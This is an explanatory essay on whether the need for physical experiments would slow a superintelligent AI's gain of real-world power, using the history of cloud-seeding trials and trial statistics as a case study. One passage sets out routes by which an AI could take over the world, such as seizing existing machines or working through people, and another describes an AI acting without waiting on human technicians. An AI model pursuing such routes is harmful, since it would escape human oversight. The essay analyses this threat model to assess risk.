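# Do physical experiments limit how fast a superintelligent AI could gain power in the world?

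## The argument that experiments would slow even a very capable AI

A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. People disagree about how soon one could gain real-world leverage, the ability to cause large, intended changes in the physical world, such as curing diseases, building weapons or weakening storms. Some expect a fast physical takeoff, in which a very capable AI gains large new leverage within months or a few years. Others expect an experimental bottleneck, a limit on progress set by how many physical tests the work requires and how long they take, however fast anyone thinks. Engineers and doctors learn much of what they know by trying things in the physical world and waiting for the results, and an AI might have to do the same.

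How long experiments take affects how soon the benefits of AI could arrive and how much time people would have to notice and respond if an AI were gaining power they didn't want it to have. The main test case for the argument is cloud seeding, the release of particles into clouds to increase rain or snow, because researchers have spent about eighty years trying to find out whether it works.

### From automated research to new machines

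In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides the case for a fast physical takeoff into two steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, and the systems they build improve so quickly that they far surpass human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then develop radical technologies within a couple of years. Epoch quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule) a year or two into the process.

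Epoch considers it quite plausible that AI could take over AI research, since its own studies found no bottleneck that clearly looked strong enough to prevent this. Predicting that AI would then build spacecraft also requires assuming that the world lacks these machines mainly because it has too few brilliant workers. That may be true of only some technologies. As Epoch points out, a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe no matter who develops it, so a forecast has to consider the technology as well as the developer. Even a project with all the talent it could use may have to wait for a metal part to wear out or a patient to relapse. AI research is a favourable case because its experiments run on computers, so success there is weak evidence about fields that experiment with cells, alloys or weather.

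Epoch argues that hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for an AI to build, but it does not conclude that progress would be slow. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical tools they control, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. Epoch suggests starting with a billion AIs that merely match top human experts, in response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, the disagreement narrows to which further abilities would make the difference.

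People have correctly worked out on paper what a technology could do before anyone built it. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, though Epoch concedes that it chose successful examples like this one to make its point. No rocket reached space for another 41 years. Few people worked on rockets for much of that time, so the delay doesn't show how long the tests had to take, but it does show that a correct calculation is little help in predicting when a technology will be built.

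### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Much of the current debate goes back to an essay of October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks forecasters should ask in the same way what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five things:

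- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. This creates serial time, which nobody can shorten by running more tests side by side, because one step must finish before the next begins.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
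- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Amodei expects even an extremely powerful AI to see only marginally further ahead than today's computers in such systems.
- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

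The experimental bottleneck comes from the speed of the outside world, the need for data and intrinsic complexity. Human constraints are separate, since a regulator can delay a technology that already works. They would also restrict a hostile AI less than a well-behaved one; Amodei argues that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way.

Both sides can draw on the essay, because Amodei also thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually get around many of these limits. It might, for instance, invent a laboratory method that replaces live animal experiments. He guesses that AI would speed up biology tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make them, which suggests that they depend more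 on skill than on lengthy trial and error. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both would mean progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more, so he doubts that anyone can skip an initial delay, when experiments have to run and be repeated some minimum number of times. After that delay, he thinks a great deal could happen in parallel. He says himself that these are guesses, and a list of limits does not establish how tight each one is. To be confident in a ceiling, one would have to show for each limit that no quicker route exists.

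Amodei has held to this middle position since. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect change that is "extremely fast, but not instant". He said that even with an AI able to invent every cure, somebody would still have to make the discoveries, manufacture the drugs and get them through regulation. He sounded bolder in November 2026. In a clip transcribed by the blogger Manton Reece in *Disease relics* (2026), he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". His 2024 essay had allowed that some rare cancers might persist. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and some doctors called the timeline impossible. *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*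 (Shrivastav) reported that drug company executives replied that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval.

"Experiments and clinical trials will still take time," Amodei said in remarks published in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* He added that AI could speed them up substantially and that only early results exist so far. He and his critics agree that experiments and trials take time, but they disagree about how much AI can shorten them.

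Even if slow experiments held up an AI's development of new technology, it could still gain power through existing machines and people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond, but he thinks a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It could seize control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up research on robots, or work through people it never meets. Of these routes, only the research on robots requires many physical experiments.

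### How far faster thinking can shorten a project

Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, which here covers reading, designing and calculating, and let s be the factor by which thinking becomes faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, is waiting for physical results. If the waiting stays as it is, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning to show how little extra processors speed up a job when they can share only part of it.

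In a ten-year project with four years of waiting, p is 0.6. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the six years of thought shrink to about seven months, and the project takes 4.6 years, a speed-up of about 2.2. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 4.1 years. The speed-up can't exceed 2.5, however large s is, because the four years of waiting remain.

People who expect a very fast takeoff accept this arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They imagine a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

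As thinking gets faster, waiting also takes up a larger share of the remaining time. In the ten-year project, that share rises from 40% to more than 98% once thought is a hundred times faster. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects the same in medicine, where she writes that regulation and slow clinical trials will hold back progress more than ever in the age of AI, and that billions spent on faster pre-clinical research will not help. Effort would therefore be well spent on shortening the wait. Halving it from four years to two raises the project's maximum speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times, which no increase in thinking speed could do if the wait stayed at four years.

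If thought became a hundred times faster, a single project could go ten times faster only if fixed waiting made up no more than about 9% of its original time. Few drug projects would meet that condition. Amodei's tenfold figure for biology does not require each project to go ten times faster, however, because he is counting discoveries across a whole field. A laboratory that runs fifty independent projects at once gets fifty results in the time of one, even if no project finishes sooner. The formula therefore limits a technology that needs a long chain of steps, each building on the last, much more than it limits a field with many separate lines of research.

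### How many cases a test needs

The formula takes the waiting as given, but in many fields its length depends on how many cases a test requires. The reason is natural variability, which is how much an outcome differs from case to case without any intervention. One winter storm may drop twice as much snow as the next, so heavy snow from a single seeded storm is no evidence that seeding worked. Researchers deal with this by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides which cases they treat, and then comparing the average of the treated group with that of the untreated group. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases for each group:

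cases per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The effect is the difference between the two averages that researchers want to detect. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical case lies from the average. The 16 comes from two conventions, that a useless treatment should produce a false positive only 5% of the time and that a real effect of the chosen size should show up in 80% of trials. On the bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The square of their sum is 7.84, and this is doubled to about 16 because both averages are uncertain.

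Suppose the standard deviation is 50% of the mean. Detecting a treatment that raises the average by 50% would then take about 16 cases per group. Detecting a 10% increase would take 400 per group, and a 5% increase would take 1,600, because halving the effect quadruples the number of cases needed. Amodei's explanation of why clinical trials are so slow rests on the same relationship. He attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life, and he expects trials of strong treatments to go faster.

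When a trial has to wait for natural events, the number of cases it needs determines how many years it takes. If a mountain range had forty suitable storms a winter, a trial looking for a 10% effect would need 800 storms in total, or twenty winters. A trial looking for a 5% effect would need eighty winters.

Intelligence can directly reduce the number of cases an experiment needs by improving prediction. If researchers can forecast what would have happened in each case without treatment, they can compare each result with its forecast, and only the forecast errors still count as noise. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with the untreated outcomes, where 0 means they are useless and 1 means they are perfect, the number of cases needed is multiplied by (1 − r²).

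| Correlation r | Factor (1 − r²) | Cases per group for a 10% effect | Cases per group for a 5% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 204 | 816 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 76 | 304 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 39 | 156 |

Moderately accurate forecasts reduce the number of cases a trial needs by surprisingly little. A correlation of 0.5 between forecast and outcome reduces it by a quarter, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.7. A correlation of 0.9 would shorten the imagined twenty-winter trial to about four winters. Whether an AI could forecast that well depends on how chaotic the system is and how well instruments can measure its starting state. The formula also assumes that the treatment reaches its target and that the researchers measure the outcome accurately. If either assumption is false, a trial can fail however many cases it has.

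### Ways to need fewer or shorter tests

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the assumption that the time spent waiting for experiments is fixed. They argue that a population of first-rate minds running at 10,000 times human speed would notice that it was mostly waiting for experiments and would work on reducing the wait. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite space probes. Launches are so expensive that engineers take great care to get each probe right and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth when they think of a new experiment.

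The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes six ways to get by with fewer or shorter tests. These are claims about what a sufficiently capable mind could do, and each needs checking against technologies that people have tried to develop.

- Reuse old data. A better reasoner may find that past observations already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory at the eclipse of 1919, and they think careful people could already tell that it was right. In a trial, old records can also improve the forecasts and so raise r.
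- Find a faster test that is about as reliable. This shortens each wait, and with it the share 1 − p.
- Run many quick tests in parallel. Each may be less reliable than the slow test it replaces, but together they can give an answer of similar quality sooner. In the example of the storms, ten similar mountain ranges would supply 800 cases in two winters, provided that seeding works alike in all of them.
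- Combine several tests in one. The results are harder to untangle, which is a good bargain for a mind that finds analysis cheap and waiting expensive.
- Build faster instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering from a laboratory a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug that the AI wants to try, in place of many separate orders. They also imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI need not wait for human technicians to carry out its instructions.
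- Build for every likely answer. An AI that cannot tell which of ten theories is true might design a device that works under all ten and skip the test. When engineers first put up GPS satellites, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they programmed them with two clocks, one that applied Einstein's theory and one that did not.

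## Early cloud-seeding trials and why their results did not hold

Cloud seeding is a good case for checking how far clever experimenters can get by with fewer or shorter tests, because its first step takes only minutes and researchers had it working by 1946. The slow part was efficacy evaluation, or finding out whether an intervention causes the claimed effect and how large that effect is. In the 1960s and 1970s, scientists in the United States and Israel ran large randomised trials and reported big effects from several of them. Hardly any of those effects held up when others reanalysed the data or repeated the trials.

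### How seeding is meant to work

Cloud droplets often stay liquid well below 0°C, because a droplet needs a speck of suitable material to start freezing. Meteorologists call this liquid supercooled water. Seeding starts the freezing with silver iodide or dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide). Ice forms readily on particles of silver iodide, whose crystals resemble those of ice. Pellets of dry ice chill the air so much that ice crystals form without a speck.

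Once a few crystals exist, they grow by taking water from the droplets. Water molecules escape more easily from liquid than from ice at the same temperature, so air in balance with droplets contains more vapour than air in balance with ice. *Wintertime Orographic Cloud Seeding* (Rauber, Geerts and colleagues, 2019) puts the excess at about 1% for each degree below freezing, so at −15°C a cloud that is saturated for its droplets is about 15% oversaturated for ice. Vapour settles on the crystals, the droplets evaporate to replace it, and the crystals become heavy enough to fall as snow, which may melt into rain on the way down. Alfred Wegener proposed this process in 1911, and Tor Bergeron and Walter Findeisen worked it out in the 1930s.

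Seeding can fail at any of these steps. The silver iodide may miss the cloud, or the cloud may already have enough ice. Too many crystals can form, leaving each with too little water to grow heavy enough to fall, which meteorologists call overseeding. Dynamic seeding, a different strategy, relies on the heat that water releases as it freezes. If a summer cloud freezes quickly enough, the heat may make it grow taller and rain more.

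### A changed cloud is not more rain

Vincent Schaefer showed in 1946 that dry ice turns a supercooled cloud into ice crystals, and Bernard Vonnegut soon showed the same for silver iodide. The early flights over stratus, a flat and even layer of cloud, were convincing. The National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* explains that the layer was uniform over a large area and barely changed during the experiment, the droplets turned to ice where and when theory predicted, and researchers could repeat the result as often as they liked. They didn't need statistics because they could rely on physical evaluation, which means judging an intervention by observing each step of its mechanism.

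Customers, however, were paying for water that reached the ground. Commercial seeding spread widely in the 1950s, as did distrust of the successes its operators claimed. Braham (1979), in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, recalls that some critics accused operators of manipulating their data. Bach (1977), in *An Interpretive History of Thirty-Years (1945-1975) of Weather Modification*, counted 5 reported cloud-modification experiments in 1946 and 61 in 1964. These counts include work on fog and hail.

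A seeded cloud that turns to ice might have snowed without seeding, or its snow might evaporate or fall somewhere else. Most rain clouds also change from minute to minute, so an observer can't tell which changes the seeding caused. As late as 2003, the National Academies panel wrote that scientists could not trace the physical effects from seeding to rain on the ground. Rain was also hard to measure, because a gauge measures only one spot and a few big storms bring most of a region's water. The statistician Jerzy Neyman pointed out that rainfall records contain many days with no rain and a few with extreme amounts, and that seeding might affect both. Because researchers could not observe the whole chain of events, they compared seeded days with unseeded ones.

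### Project Whitetop

Braham's group at the University of Chicago ran Project Whitetop near West Plains, Missouri, in the summers of 1960 to 1964. To avoid the criticisms of the previous decade, they fixed much of the procedure in advance. Each morning they used a forecasting rule to decide whether the day was suitable. Two statisticians prepared sealed envelopes with instructions to seed or not to seed, and the field staff opened an envelope only after settling everything else about the day. A professor at another university tabulated the rain-gauge charts before he learned which days the aircraft had flown.

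The procedure produced 102 seeded and 96 unseeded days. On seeded days, three light aircraft released silver iodide for six hours along a 30-mile line. The researchers compared rain in the target area downwind with rain in the control area, which was the rest of a circle 60 miles in radius.

Seeding appeared to reduce the rain. Statistical support for a decrease was very weak in the gauge data but moderate to strong in the radar data. The team then divided the days by the height of the tallest clouds, which it had not planned to do. On days with cloud tops between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, rain seemed to rise by 68 to 100%. On the 85 days with taller clouds, it seemed to fall sharply. Braham thought the team had overseeded the tall clouds. His aircraft had released far more silver iodide than earlier projects had, and Missouri's clouds contained surprisingly large amounts of natural ice.

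The explanation is plausible, but grouping the days by cloud height is a weak basis for it. Braham acknowledged that some clouds may have passed 40,000 feet because of the seeding. If so, seeding affected which group a day fell into, and the comparison within each group was no longer randomized.

Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistical testing, reanalysed the Whitetop data at Berkeley with Elizabeth Scott and others. *The 2005 Neyman Lecture* (Brillinger, 2008) recounts that Neyman and Scott had studied a Swiss hail experiment and noticed more rain on seeded days in Zurich, about 120 km from the seeding. To test Neyman's theory that seeding could affect rainfall far away, they looked for similar effects around Whitetop and found less rain on seeded days as far as 180 miles away, even upwind. Meteorologists objected that no known process could carry the effect there.

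The Berkeley group then found that the shortage was concentrated on days with some easterly wind. On those days, several places had less rain on seeded days than on unseeded days in the ten hours before seeding was due to start. In one area, the seeded days had 79% less. Seeding can't affect earlier rain, so in 1971, seven years after the last flight, the group suggested that something had gone wrong with the randomisation. They advised "extreme caution" about any conclusion from Whitetop.

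Braham replied that the Berkeley group had chosen the easterly days after seeing the results, and that dry spells tend to persist, so days with a dry afternoon will often have had a dry morning. He also objected that few of the group's comparisons were significant. Four of the 24 in their table fall below the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one, but the comparisons overlap, so four is less striking than it seems. Neyman also complained that the staff had sometimes departed from their rule for choosing days. Braham rightly answered that they always opened the envelope after choosing the day, so the departures could not have favoured either the seeded or the unseeded days.

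The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Seeded days were drier overall in both the target and control areas, and Braham also thought this was probably because the randomisation had failed to balance the background weather. He came to regard Whitetop as an exploratory experiment, which could suggest hypotheses but not settle them. He thought somebody should repeat it but doubted anyone would, because it had given evidence that seeding reduced rain in a region that barely has enough.

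### Climax and the Colorado River

Researchers in Colorado repeated their experiment, and for some years it seemed successful. Lewis Grant of Colorado State University ran the first trial, Climax I, near the town of Climax from 1960 to 1965, seeding winter storms from generators on the ground. He defined the trial unit in advance as a 24-hour period with a forecast of at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at a nearby town. Snow increased overall, but the statistical support was weak. When the team split the days by air temperature at the 500-millibar pressure level, roughly 5.5 km up, they found that the increases came mainly from the warmer days.

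Testing many subgroups on the same data creates multiplicity, a risk of false positives that grows with each test. Grant recognised the risk and ran Climax II for five more years as a confirmatory trial, in which researchers fix the hypothesis, measurements and analysis in advance to test an earlier finding. Its results seemed to agree with those of Climax I and were statistically stronger. They also fitted a physical explanation. The team took the 500-millibar temperature to be the cloud-top temperature, and a 1968 report indicated that clouds with warmer tops lacked natural ice. In 1973 a National Academy of Sciences panel wrote of Climax that "it has been demonstrated that precipitation can be substantially increased".

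The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages water in the American West, had already based a much larger trial on these results. The Colorado River Basin Pilot Project ran from 1970 to 1975 over more than 3,000 square km of the San Juan Mountains, with up to 87 recording gauges. The contractor who measured the snow did not know which days the project had seeded. Braham reports the results for 71 seeded and 76 unseeded days. Less snow fell on seeded days at 16 of the 18 stations with complete records, but the difference was not significant.

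Analysts then noticed that silver iodide from a previous day, or from another project upwind, might have reached the mountains on as many as 22 of the unseeded days. Removing those days was defensible, and it reversed the direction of the result. Now 16 of the 18 stations showed more snow with seeding, though the result was still not statistically significant. The clouds had also changed a good deal within single 24-hour periods, so the analysts divided the days into six-hour blocks. Some types of cloud then appeared to give substantially more snow when seeded. In March 1979, Braham took this as support for Climax and called the project a scientific success and an operational failure.

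In a 2025 account, Art Rangno, the project's forecaster in all five winters, describes how the Climax results came to be withdrawn. In November 1975 a local newspaper reported that a project meteorologist planned to reanalyse the Colorado State experiments, and the experimenters began rechecking them too. By 1977 the experimenters acknowledged that chance had given the seeded warm days heavier natural storms. In October 1979, at a conference in Banff, they withdrew the results of both Climax trials.

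At the same conference, Rangno showed that luck also explained the results of a third Colorado State experiment, at Wolf Creek Pass, which seeded clouds in three winters chosen at random from six. There are only 20 ways to choose three winters from six. In a comparison of whole winters, even if the seeded winters had been the three snowiest, that result would have had a one in 20 chance of occurring if seeding had no effect.

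Rangno later found that the team had chosen the control stations for Climax I midway through the trial, and that the apparent effect stopped growing once the choice was fixed. In 1987, seventeen years after Climax II ended, a reanalysis found errors in how the team had assigned snowfall to storm days. The errors mostly favoured seeding, and Climax II showed no effect once they were corrected. Research aircraft had meanwhile found far more natural ice in the warmer clouds than the 1968 report indicated. By Rangno's account, the argument went on until about 1995.

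Rangno is a long-standing critic of seeding and has a stake in this story. But Rauber and colleagues agree with him on the main point, even though three of them work for Idaho Power, which seeds clouds. They judge the statistical results of Climax, Wolf Creek Pass and the pilot project unreliable because of design flaws, the mistaken assumption about cloud tops and errors in handling data.

### Israel

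Israel's results held up longer. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) reviews the three earlier trials. Israel-1 covered 364 days between 1961 and 1967. Each day, aircraft were assigned at random to seed either the north or the centre of the country, and the other region served as the control. Rain increased by 15%, a result that would occur in about 9 of 1,000 such trials if seeding did nothing. Israel-2, with 388 days from 1969 to 1975, found a 13% increase in the north. Israel began seeding there routinely in 1975 and continued for 38 years. Israel-3, which ran in the south until 1995, found no benefit.

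In this case a second trial had agreed with the first, and many experts accepted the result. In the 1990s, about a quarter of a century after Israel-1 ended, Rangno and Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington argued that the increase in rain during Israel-1 was due to chance and that the increase in Israel-2 came from naturally heavy rain over a much wider area. *On the State of Cloud Seeding for Rain Enhancement* reports their argument and gives a physical reason for scepticism: sea spray and desert dust already seed the region's clouds, and much of the silver iodide never reached the right height at the right time.

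Defenders had again divided the data into subgroups. A 1992 reanalysis, *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*, reported a 26% increase in rainfall on 202 days without dust haze and no effect on 182 days with it. The dust explanation was physically plausible, but it came after the results were known. Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, reexamined Israel-2 and the routine seeding that followed. They concluded that seeding had produced no net increase in rainfall over the target areas, and Levin and colleagues repeated this in a reply to critics.

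The Israel Water Authority finally paid for a new trial, Israel-4, which began in 2013. Its committee fixed in advance the target area, the statistical test and the conditions for including a day. To reduce noise, it also replaced the usual control area with a computer forecast of rain in the target area. Simulations indicated that the trial needed about 300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in rain, and the committee expected 35 to 40 a year. The authority stopped the trial after seven winters. The estimated increase was 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of −11% to +16%, and Israel ended routine seeding.

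That interval still includes the 13% from Israel-2. To detect an increase of 13% as reliably as one of 20%, the trial would have needed about 700 cases, or about 19 winters. Israel-4 also can't show whether seeding worked in the 1970s. Air pollution may have changed the clouds since then, so seeding could have worked at first and later stopped working. When a trial takes decades to repeat, the effect it measures may change in the meantime.

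### Florida

The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment, or FACE, tested dynamic seeding. Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dropped silver iodide flares into the tops of growing summer clouds, hoping that neighbouring clouds would merge into larger storms. In early work they reported that single seeded clouds produced about twice as much rain as unseeded ones.

The first phase, FACE-1, ran for five summers between 1970 and 1976 and produced 39 seeded and 36 unseeded days. The days to seed were chosen at random, and the scientists who judged whether the clouds were suitable did not know which days had been chosen. But Braham reports that the team changed its flares in 1975 and its aircraft in 1976, and that its statistical approach and the subgroups it examined kept changing. A day also counted only if enough suitable clouds developed or the crew found clouds that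 warranted at least 60 flares. Seeding might have affected how the clouds developed, and therefore which days counted.

NOAA treated FACE-1 as exploratory and began a confirmatory trial, FACE-2, in 1978. *On the State of Cloud Seeding for Rain Enhancement* reports that FACE-2 failed to confirm the earlier result. The correction took about five years from the end of FACE-1, much less than in Colorado or Israel, because the team that made the original claim also organised the trial that tested it.

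### What better reasoning could have fixed

If researchers test twenty independent subgroups at the 5% level and seeding does nothing, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. A more careful reasoner who knew how many subgroups a team had tried would have discounted its best result. The investigators' hopes also biased the results. Rangno believes that the Climax team sincerely expected an effect and chose control stations that made one appear. The team also received $468,000 in 1968 to design the pilot project while its own follow-up trials were still running. A reasoner with no stake in the answer could have caught this bias with the data already on file.

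Several other errors could also have been found from existing information. The mistakes in the Climax II storm days were in the records from the start. Working forecasters in Colorado knew that cloud tops did not stay near the 500-millibar level, but, as Rangno recalls, nobody invited them to the planning meetings. Even if the seeded days had heavier storms by chance, this could be detected, because those storms would also have brought more snow to places that nobody seeded. A very capable AI could probably have done in days the work that took critics seventeen years for Climax II and about twenty for Israel-2. For most of that time nobody was waiting for a storm, so the record overstates how much of the delay came from experiments.

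But catching these errors would only have shown that seeding was unproven, not whether it added 10% to the snow, 3%, or nothing. Any effect was small compared with the natural variability, and the data contained too few cases for even the best analysis to tell the two apart.

Better controls would have helped somewhat. At Whitetop, rain in the target and control areas had a correlation of 0.58 on unseeded days. Such a control reduces the number of cases needed by only about a third, according to the formula given earlier for the value of a forecast. A near-perfect forecast of each storm would help far more. The National Academies panel noted that meteorologists with such a forecast could test seeding just by comparing the forecast with the rain that fell. It added that this would require a complete model of the cloud and instruments to measure its starting state, neither of which was likely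 in the foreseeable future. An AI might supply the model, but someone would still have to make the measurements.

Poor instruments were a limit of the same kind. Whitetop had 49 gauges in a circle of about 11,300 square miles, or one for every 230 square miles, and no later analysis can recover how much rain fell between them. Researchers also could not have deduced how much natural ice the Colorado clouds contained. They had to measure it from aircraft with suitable probes. With better reasoning, they could have sent those aircraft before the pilot project instead of near its end, which might have saved five winters of work.

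### The 2003 verdict

In October 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research*. Its best-known conclusion, which Rauber and colleagues quote, was that there was still "no convincing scientific proof of the efficacy of intentional weather modification efforts". The panel did not dispute the basic physics, and it saw strong indications of an effect in some cases, but nobody had tested whether they were statistically significant and repeatable.

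The Weather Modification Association, whose members include scientists, water managers and people in the seeding business, appointed six members to respond to the National Research Council's report. In *The Weather Modification Association's Response to the National Research Council's Report*, Boe, Bomar and colleagues (2004) objected that no one on the Council's panel had experience running seeding programmes. Their main complaint was that the panel wanted randomised experiments, strong statistics, physical measurements and replication, a standard the association thought few problems in atmospheric science could meet. The association argued that global warming would also be unproven by this standard, yet the panel accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, which no one has tested in a randomised trial.

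The comparison between cloud seeding and climate science is weaker than it looks, because cloud seeding can be tested in randomised trials. Researchers had randomised storms for forty years, and the favourable results had repeatedly failed on re-examination, which is a reason to ask for more proof. Climate scientists cannot randomise a planet, so they have to rely on other evidence, and they have many independent measurements that agree.

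The association has a better case for practical decisions. Seeding is cheap, and by one estimate for California's Kern River, cited by Rauber and colleagues, it pays for itself if it adds just 1% to the flow. In the earlier example of storms whose snowfall varies by 50% of the average, detecting a 1% effect would take about 40,000 storms in each group. A water manager can therefore reasonably pay for seeding that no feasible trial could show to work. That argument does not help someone who needs to know that seeding works, or who wants to make it stronger by trial and error, because they could not tell an improvement from a wet year.

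The panel also pointed out that research funding had fallen for three decades because proof was lacking, and that this fall was one reason the wait for proof had been so long. The two sides largely agreed on the remedy. Boe and colleagues supported the call for new randomised experiments with modern measurements, and they wanted one in the mountains of the American West. Wyoming began such a trial in 2008.

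## Cloud-seeding experiments in Wyoming, Australia and Idaho

The Wyoming researchers avoided most of the faults that had undermined the trials of the 1960s and 1970s, but after six winters they still could not tell whether seeding had added any snow. Australian researchers found an increase in the same period. A project in Idaho then used radar to follow seeded snow from the aircraft to the mountainside. This showed how seeding works, but not how much water it adds in a winter.

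### Wyoming's two mountain ranges

The Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program ran from 2008 to 2014 over two neighbouring ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. It used a crossover design, in which the team randomly chose one range to seed from ground generators during each suitable storm and used the other as the control. A storm that brings heavy snow to both ranges has little effect on the comparison. A consistent difference in snowfall between the ranges also has little effect, because each range is seeded in some storms and serves as the control in others.

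The team also put three gauges at every site so that it could spot a faulty one. It placed the main gauges in forest clearings, which are sheltered from the wind that blows snow past a gauge. Rauber and colleagues report that a gauge misses less than 15% of the snow at the wind speeds usual in those clearings.

*Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* (Geerts and Rauber, 2022) reports that the Wyoming team planned for 100 to 150 cases, assuming that seeding would add 15 to 20% to a storm's snow. The team collected 118 usable cases. The result had a p-value of 0.28, which means that if seeding did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 28% of the time. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the average increase as 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

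The researchers estimated that they might reach the usual 5% significance threshold with about 1,000 cases. They had collected just under 20 a winter, so this would take about 50 years. To get the same certainty from 118 cases, they would have to cut the unexplained variance by a factor of 1,000/118, or about 8.5. By the formula given earlier, a forecast would need a correlation of about 0.94 with the variation left over after the comparison with the control range. Predicting that variation is harder than predicting snowfall in general.

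Even 1,000 cases may be too few. If 150 cases are enough to detect a 15% increase, the rule of thumb for trial sizes implies that detecting a 5% increase would take about 1,350 cases and a 3% increase about 3,750. At Wyoming's pace, 3,750 cases would take 190 winters.

An AI with enough money and equipment could use ten pairs of ranges at once, shortening the wait for 1,000 cases to about five winters. The Wyoming researchers ruled out a longer trial partly because of its cost. But results from different ranges may not be comparable, since Geerts and Rauber think seeding may well work better over moist coastal mountains than over dry interior ones.

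Better reasoning before the trial would have helped less. The planners assumed 15 to 20%, which was optimistic given how many earlier results of that size had not held up. Someone who assumed 5% would have seen that six winters were not enough and could have saved the money, but still would not have known whether seeding worked.

### Simulating each storm with and without seeding

The researchers simulated each of the 118 Wyoming cases on a computer, with and without seeding, and took the difference in snowfall as the effect. Both runs start from the same weather, which is impossible with real storms, so natural variability largely cancels out. Nobody has to wait for another storm, either.

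They made 72 versions of each case, about 9,000 in all, varying the weather data, the way the model represented clouds and seeding, and the number of natural particles in the air. Rauber and colleagues report a median increase of 5% in storms that contained supercooled water, with the middle half of the results between 3% and 7%. Across all storms in the six winters, the median increase was only 1.5%, because many were unsuitable for seeding.

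The model simulated natural snow well. Simulations of this kind can reproduce a season's snowfall in the western mountains to within 10% of measurements. That error is larger than the 5% effect of seeding, but much of it should cancel because it appears in both the seeded and unseeded runs. The difference between the runs is more doubtful because it depends entirely on how the model represents seeding. The model has to calculate how silver iodide spreads over rough ground, how much of it clumps together or washes out, and how many particles start an ice crystal at each temperature.

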